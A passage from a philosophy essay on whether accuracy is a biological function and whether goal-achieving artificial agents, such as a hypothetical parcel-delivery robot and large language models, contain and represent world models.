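Tyler Burge thinks that cases like the false alarm reveal a "root mismatch" between representation and biology. Accuracy is a relation between a representation and what it represents, while biological functions are practical contributions to survival and reproduction. In Burge's view, accuracy doesn't help an animal in itself, so being accurate can't be a biological function. A predator detector's function is to start an escape, not to detect predators. He doesn't deny that accurate perception often helps, as a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses, but he thinks that when it does, the animal's response makes the contribution.

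Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Accuracy does not further survival and reproduction in itself.
2. A capacity is a biological function only if it furthers survival and reproduction in itself.
3. So accuracy is not a biological function.

Graham accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2, because the same reasoning would mean that pumping blood isn't a function of the heart. Pumping blood helps an animal only because the blood carries oxygen to the muscles, which the animal uses to escape or find food. If premise 2 were true, only things like feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing would be functions. Graham's polar bear example is closer to the case of accuracy, because the fur has the function of matching the snow, and matching is a relation between the fur and something else. The match is useful only because it hides the bear from its prey.

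Burge imagines an animal whose predator detector often goes off for no reason. Each time it does, the animal runs and becomes stronger and more agile, which makes it better at escaping real predators. Burge says that a false alarm in this animal involves no biological failure of any kind. Graham replies that a trait can have several functions, as a tongue is for both eating and talking. The false alarm succeeds at one function, giving the animal exercise, but fails at another, representing danger correctly. If the detector had missed real predators, or located them in the wrong place, being fit would not have saved the animal. The detector is often wrong because a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but it was useful to the animal's ancestors because it was right when there was a predator.

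Graham's reply seems right, and the simulations fit it well. In an environment with one goal, preserving order contributes nothing to an agent's success, so there would be no reason to call it a function. With many goals, it helps explain why some perceivers leave more offspring than others. Accuracy can therefore be a function in some animals and not in others, and we have to study how they live to find out which.

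This is only a limited objection to Burge, who was mainly arguing against theories that *identify* misrepresentation with a failure of function. Graham does not defend those theories and even describes a case that counts against them, a creature that now feeds like a plant, has no predators, and never uses its still-working perceptual system. Its perceptions could be accurate or inaccurate although they no longer have any function. Someone like Millikan would presumably answer that their content comes from what they did for the creature's ancestors.

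The reply is a bigger problem for Hutto and Myin, who relied on Burge's claim that accuracy is not a biological function when they denied that a frog's states have content. They can no longer take that claim for granted. But Graham starts with perceptions that already have accuracy conditions and asks whether being accurate is one of their functions, so his argument can't show that the frog's states have accuracy conditions.

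### What success is evidence of

An animal's success at one goal is weak evidence that it perceives its surroundings accurately, because sorting things into good and bad may be enough. The evidence is stronger if the animal uses the same percepts for goals that make different demands on them, and stronger still if it has too many goals to have separate percepts for each. Even then, success is evidence only that the animal perceives the distinctions that matter to those goals. It doesn't show that the animal's states are true or false in the way sentences are, since the simulated perceivers succeed by preserving an order or distinguishing between states.

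By this standard, a desert ant's success in getting home is weak evidence by itself that the ant has an estimate of distance. Stronger evidence comes from the ways researchers have made it fail. A change of goal could be just as informative about a rat. Suppose a rat has only ever run a maze for food, and on the first day it is thirsty, it goes straight to water it used to run past. It must have recorded where the water was when this did not help it reach its goal. A rat that had learned only which turns lead to food could not have done the same.

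## Artificial agents trained to reach goals: what their world models represent

Changing a rat's goal can reveal what it has recorded about a maze. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about artificial agents: if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer who knows only what it does when given each goal can work out roughly how its surroundings respond to its actions. This leaves open whether the agent itself represents what the observer has worked out, and so whether the agent could be wrong about it.

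### With and without a predictive model

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It has no language and receives each goal as a code for a room. One door on its usual route is stiff, and a push opens it only 70 per cent of the time. Engineers train the robot by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, and they reward it only for reaching the goal.

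The robot learns a *policy*, which determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far. A *model-based* robot also has a component that predicts the results of actions. It might store 0.7 as the chance that a push opens the stiff door, work out that it will need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, pushes on average, and compare this with the time a detour would take. A *model-free* robot has no such component. Training adjusts its policy until it takes whichever route is usually quicker. The distinction is not entirely sharp. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

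In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and perceiving without any inner representation. Barbara Webb's robot cricket works this way, and engineers have since built model-free agents that perform many tasks. Richens and colleagues asked whether such agents could become fully general without learning a world model. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of every *transition probability*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

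### What competence guarantees

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the transition probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Its goals consist of subgoals that it must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. Some goals require several subgoals in order, and some can be achieved by completing any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

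The agent must also be fairly competent. If its *failure rate* is δ, then for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent. They prove that its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

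For the stiff door, with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals up to depth 201, this is √(0.42/180), or about 5 percentage points. Goals about four times as deep would halve the error. Even if the failure rate were 0.9, the estimate would be within 15 points. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens 1 per cent of the time, the permitted error at depth 201 is slightly more than 1 percentage point, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible.

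### Betting on a door

In the proof, the agent faces what amounts to a series of bets. Suppose there are two buttons near the stiff door. The robot's goal is either to press the green button and then have the door open at least *k* times in 100 pushes, or to press the red button and then have it open fewer than *k* times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters.

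| *k* | Chance of at least *k* openings | Chance of fewer than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99% | 1% | Green |
| 65 | 88% | 12% | Green |
| 70 | 55% | 45% | Green |
| 71 | 46% | 54% | Red |
| 75 | 16% | 84% | Red |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches from green to red between 70 and 71. An observer who has never seen the door can infer from this that it opens about 70 per cent of the time. (Each push counts as two subgoals, getting to the door to push it and the result, and pressing the button counts as one more, so these goals have depth 201.)

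The result is only slightly less precise for a less competent robot. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may press the wrong button whenever that button has at least half the right one's chance of success. It can therefore choose wrongly when *k* is from 69 to 72, but it must still press green at 68 and red at 73.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goal the agents could handle. Good average performance may therefore be enough for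 the procedure to work in practice, at least in a world this small.

The procedure doesn't work for *myopic* agents, whose goals all depend on what happens immediately after their first action. Suppose a push opens the door 70 per cent of the time and a kick opens it 20 per cent of the time. A robot with one chance to open the door should push. But it should also push if the figures are 3 and 2 per cent, so its choice shows which action is better but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy can't be used to put useful bounds on any transition probability. Ramsey's chicken may be myopic, since it only has to leave a caterpillar alone. The result shows that myopic agents can do without a world model, though they may still have one.

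### Coin tosses, hidden states and local knowledge

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random. A robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would always succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but an observer could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The observer can then base the estimate on the value of *k* at which the robot becomes more likely to press red than green, although this estimate is less precise.

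Cifuentes also shows that a much simpler pair of options is enough. In the simpler bets, the robot chooses between having the door open several times in a row and having it stay shut several times in a row. Suppose a perfectly competent robot prefers three openings in a row to a single failure, but prefers a single failure to four openings in a row. If *p* is the chance that the door opens, then

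p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴,

which puts *p* between about 0.68 and 0.72. Two choices have given nearly as much information as the whole series of bets on 100 pushes.

The theorem still holds if the agent can't see everything, and even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. The robot only has to press the right button first. It can then wander at random until it has pushed the door 100 times, and no other policy would do better. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals concern the real state of the world and not what the agent observes. If its goals concerned only its observations, it might not need the true probabilities, and an observer might be unable to recover them. So the link between such a robot and the door would come from whoever decides what counts as success, which makes it doubtful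 that the robot takes anything to be true of the door.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the assumption that an agent can be competent at every goal, because small weaknesses add up. If a robot does one step 99 per cent as well as possible, and a goal repeats that step 500 times, its chance of success is less than 1 per cent of the best possible. Lu and colleagues prove that any deterministic agent that is less than optimal and chooses its actions using only its present state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal.

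They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, the tester can accurately estimate the transition's probability from its behaviour, whatever it does elsewhere. In one comparison at depth 100, their guarantee limited the error to 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent for the earlier theorem. But the tester needs a good independent estimate of the probability to begin with, so the method is a way to audit an agent, not to learn about the world from it.

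In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, an agent explored a maze of 625 cells and planned its routes with the incomplete model it had built. The researchers put a key and a door where the agent had passed their test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by nearly the best route. When it had to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops, so its success with the key was no evidence that the rest of its model was accurate.

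### Recovering a false model

The theorem is not well suited to studying misrepresentation, because the recovered model has to be nearly accurate whenever the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose someone oils the stiff door so that it opens 90 per cent of the time, but the robot still switches buttons between 70 and 71. When *k* is 80 it presses red, although the chance of at least 80 openings is now above 99.9 per cent. The robot is no longer competent at these bets, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its model. Yet this is exactly where we would like to say that the robot takes the door to be stiffer than it is.

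Richens and colleagues show how to handle such cases by assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, and gives 70 per cent for the oiled door. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so it can't be used to prove that the agent has one.

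Without that assumption, an agent's behaviour can mislead us about its world model. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour would count as good. The robot that presses red when *k* is 80 may be wrong about the door, or right about the door and bad at comparing bets. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that we can interpret every system as pursuing some goal in some environment, usually in many ways. Some interpretations are trivial, such as those in which the system achieves its supposed goal whatever it does.

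McGregor and colleagues also find that goals and beliefs are hard to separate. A robot that uses the stairs may believe the lift is broken, or it may believe the lift works and have a goal of avoiding it. Success semantics already faced this problem because it had to rely on the contents of an animal's desires. The problem is less serious for artificial agents, because engineers can give an agent a code for one goal and see how its behaviour changes when they give it the code for another. They still have to assume that the agent has learned to treat each code as the goal they intended.

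### Information an observer can extract and information an agent uses

Suppose two robots behave identically. One stores the number 0.7 for the stiff door and uses it to choose both its bets and its routes. The other has only a vast table that lists an action for every goal and situation. The theorem applies to both. In the second robot, the information about the door is spread over the entries for different bets, and only the observer brings those entries together.

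Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or for anything else. Encoding alone isn't enough for representation on Shea's view or on teleosemantics. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that teleosemantics requires the right use as well as the right history.

A complete table would be too large to be realistic. By Cifuentes's count, a world with 20 states and 5 actions has about 2⁴⁰⁰ goals that offer two options of depth two, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that does well on many new kinds of goals must therefore be using something more compact. But the theorem's proof needs only about a hundred bets for each probability, and a table could easily hold those. So success at goals absent from the agent's training is much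 better evidence of a model than success at the test bets themselves.

The most direct test of use would be to find an internal state that carries the information about the door, alter it, and see whether the robot then acts as if the door were different. If changing 0.7 to 0.2 made the robot switch buttons at about 20, take the detour and allow more time for deliveries, one state would be guiding all these actions, whereas changing one entry in the table would alter only one action. Researchers have done something like this with neural networks that play board games. They read the position on the board from the network's activity, change the activity and check whether the next move suits the changed position.

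Richens and colleagues have two worries about such methods. Researchers usually have to train a separate program to read the network's activity, so it may be unclear whether the model is in the network or in that program. They also think the argument may be circular, because an agent that responds consistently to such changes must already have a model of what causes what. The first worry is a good reason to alter the activity as well as read it. The second would be serious if researchers assumed that the agent would respond consistently, but they learn something if they find that it does, because the robot with the table would not.

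An experimenter could also test for use without inspecting the robot's internals. After someone oils the door, the experimenter could let the robot make ordinary deliveries until it stops taking the detour, then offer it the bets again. If a single stored number guides both its deliveries and its bets, the robot should now switch buttons at about 90. If it has a separate habit for each goal, its bets should stay the same.

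### An error on which no goal depends

Suppose the robot does use a stored model, and the model is wrong only about the door of a storeroom to which nobody ever sends a parcel. The model gives the door a 50 per cent chance of opening when pushed, but the door always opens. Lu and colleagues' agents had errors rather like this, because their models treated all outcomes of an untried action as equally likely.

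In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski holds that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, so the number's meaning depends on how it was produced. Evolution, a person or *gradient descent* (the procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its score) can do the optimising, so this version of teleosemantics applies to a robot with no ancestors. If engineers trained the model to predict the result of every push, including pushes at the storeroom door, then the number means that the door opens half the time, and it is false. But if the only reward was for deliveries, nothing adjusted the number to fit the storeroom door, and it is not obvious that the number means anything.

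A defender of Demski's view could argue that the storeroom entry gets its content from a mapping rule, as a bee dance at a new angle does. Training may have shaped the whole model so that each entry matches its door, even if it never adjusted the storeroom entry. That seems right if the robot uses all the entries in the same way when it plans, because it would then rely on the storeroom entry as soon as someone sent a parcel there.

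Demski also considers a version that ignores history, on which a thing counts as optimised if supposing that it is optimised predicts its features well. This allows a creature like Swampman to have meaningful thoughts, but it also gives meaning to gas particles that happen to spell out "1+1=2". In the storeroom example, an accurate entry looks as if something had fitted it to its door, but a wrong entry, taken alone, looks just like a number with no meaning. We can recognise it as an error only by considering it together with the rest of the model, and Demski is unsure whether the theory should judge things in context or one at a time.

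In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Pesonen (2026) thinks that mental models represent something for an agent with a purpose, and that we should judge them by whether they are adequate for that purpose, not by whether they are true. Similarly, someone can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities are, but it makes no sense to ask whether, apart from this use, the pepper mill really represents Kaunas. An agent without language can acquire mental models by pursuing goals in its surroundings. On this view there is nothing wrong with the robot's model, since it is adequate for every delivery the robot makes.

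Now suppose someone does send a parcel to the storeroom. The robot expects the door to need two pushes on average, so it takes a longer route, although one push would have been enough. The natural explanation is that its model was wrong about the door, and it would be odd to say that the model *became* wrong when the order arrived. Pesonen could answer that the model had always been inadequate for a purpose that nobody yet had. That is fair, but if we count possible purposes as well as actual ones, adequacy comes very close to accuracy. Richens and colleagues make this precise by proving that an agent that is good enough at enough goals must encode nearly accurate probabilities. The two standards differ mainly for agents with a narrow range of goals, and for parts of a model that none of the agent's goals involve.

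In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) suggest that an agent's goal gives rise to both its description of its situation and the rewards that measure how good that situation is. Reinforcement learning usually treats the two separately. The paper draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. Suppose there are six ways to walk to the park. If you only want to get there, all six are equivalent and belong to one *telic state*. If you also want coffee, they divide into two telic states, one for routes that pass your café and one for routes that don't. Amir and colleagues say that such groupings need not approximate a true model of the environment.

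A robot of this kind would not distinguish a building where the storeroom door opens easily from one where it sticks, because no delivery depends on that door. It would have no view about the door, so it could not be wrong about it. That seems the right description of a robot with no entry for the storeroom. But although an agent's goals may determine which distinctions it draws, it can still be wrong about which side of a distinction something falls on. If you don't know that your café has closed, you will choose a route that passes it and arrive at the park without coffee. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a model of its environment, set aside how it acquires one, and note that the model is usually imperfect.

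### What training selects for

On Demski's view, content depends on what training optimises, which can be hard to identify. There is no general objection to letting training play the role of evolution, because Shea's theory, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains, already allows functions that don't come from biological evolution. But training may select for something other than a match with the world, most clearly in large language models. Engineers first train such a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then *fine-tune* it, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

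*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses teleosemantics to argue that these models don't represent the world as people often suppose. The first stage of training makes their internal states represent which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards what people believe. Suppose a bridge opened in 1889, but nearly everyone writes that it opened in 1890. Training on text rewards a model for predicting "1890", and human raters will probably reward the same answer. If the model's state represents the opening date, it is false, but if it represents what people believe about the date, it is true. (The paper adds that a model may not need to represent the world in order to understand things about it.)

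Others think that training does connect these models with the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is enough like selection to satisfy teleosemantics, and that the models' internal activity has truth conditions. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), point out that text carries traces of the world people write about. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they also suggest that fine-tuning can give a model functions that involve the world, because it trains the model to match its answers to the facts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, replies that a model selected in this way only borrows its connection with the world from the people who rate it.

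The bridge gives some support to Cojocariu. When people's beliefs differ from the facts, raters reward answers that match the beliefs. But the two differ only in a minority of cases, and the raters are presumably trying to reward true answers. This resembles the choice between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" for the frog. Training responded to people's approval, but that approval was used because it usually goes with truth.

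The delivery robot's reward depends on whether it gets through the door and not on what anyone believes about the door, but it can still be unclear which door its model represents, because engineers often train robots in simulation. Suppose the simulated door opened 70 per cent of the time and the real door opens 90 per cent of the time. Training fitted the number the model stores for the door to the simulated one. If the number represents the simulated door, it is accurate, and the engineers' mistake was to use the robot in a different building, but if it represents the real door, it is false.

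Demski's approach favours the second answer, because it allows one optimisation process to depend on another. Gradient descent fitted the number to the simulation, and the engineers had tried to fit the simulation to the building. The number would then borrow its connection with the real door from the engineers, much as Cojocariu says a language model borrows its connection from raters. That connection can become direct if the robot keeps learning at work. If the number rises from 0.7 towards 0.9 because the door opens more often than the model predicted, the real door's behaviour is now correcting the number.
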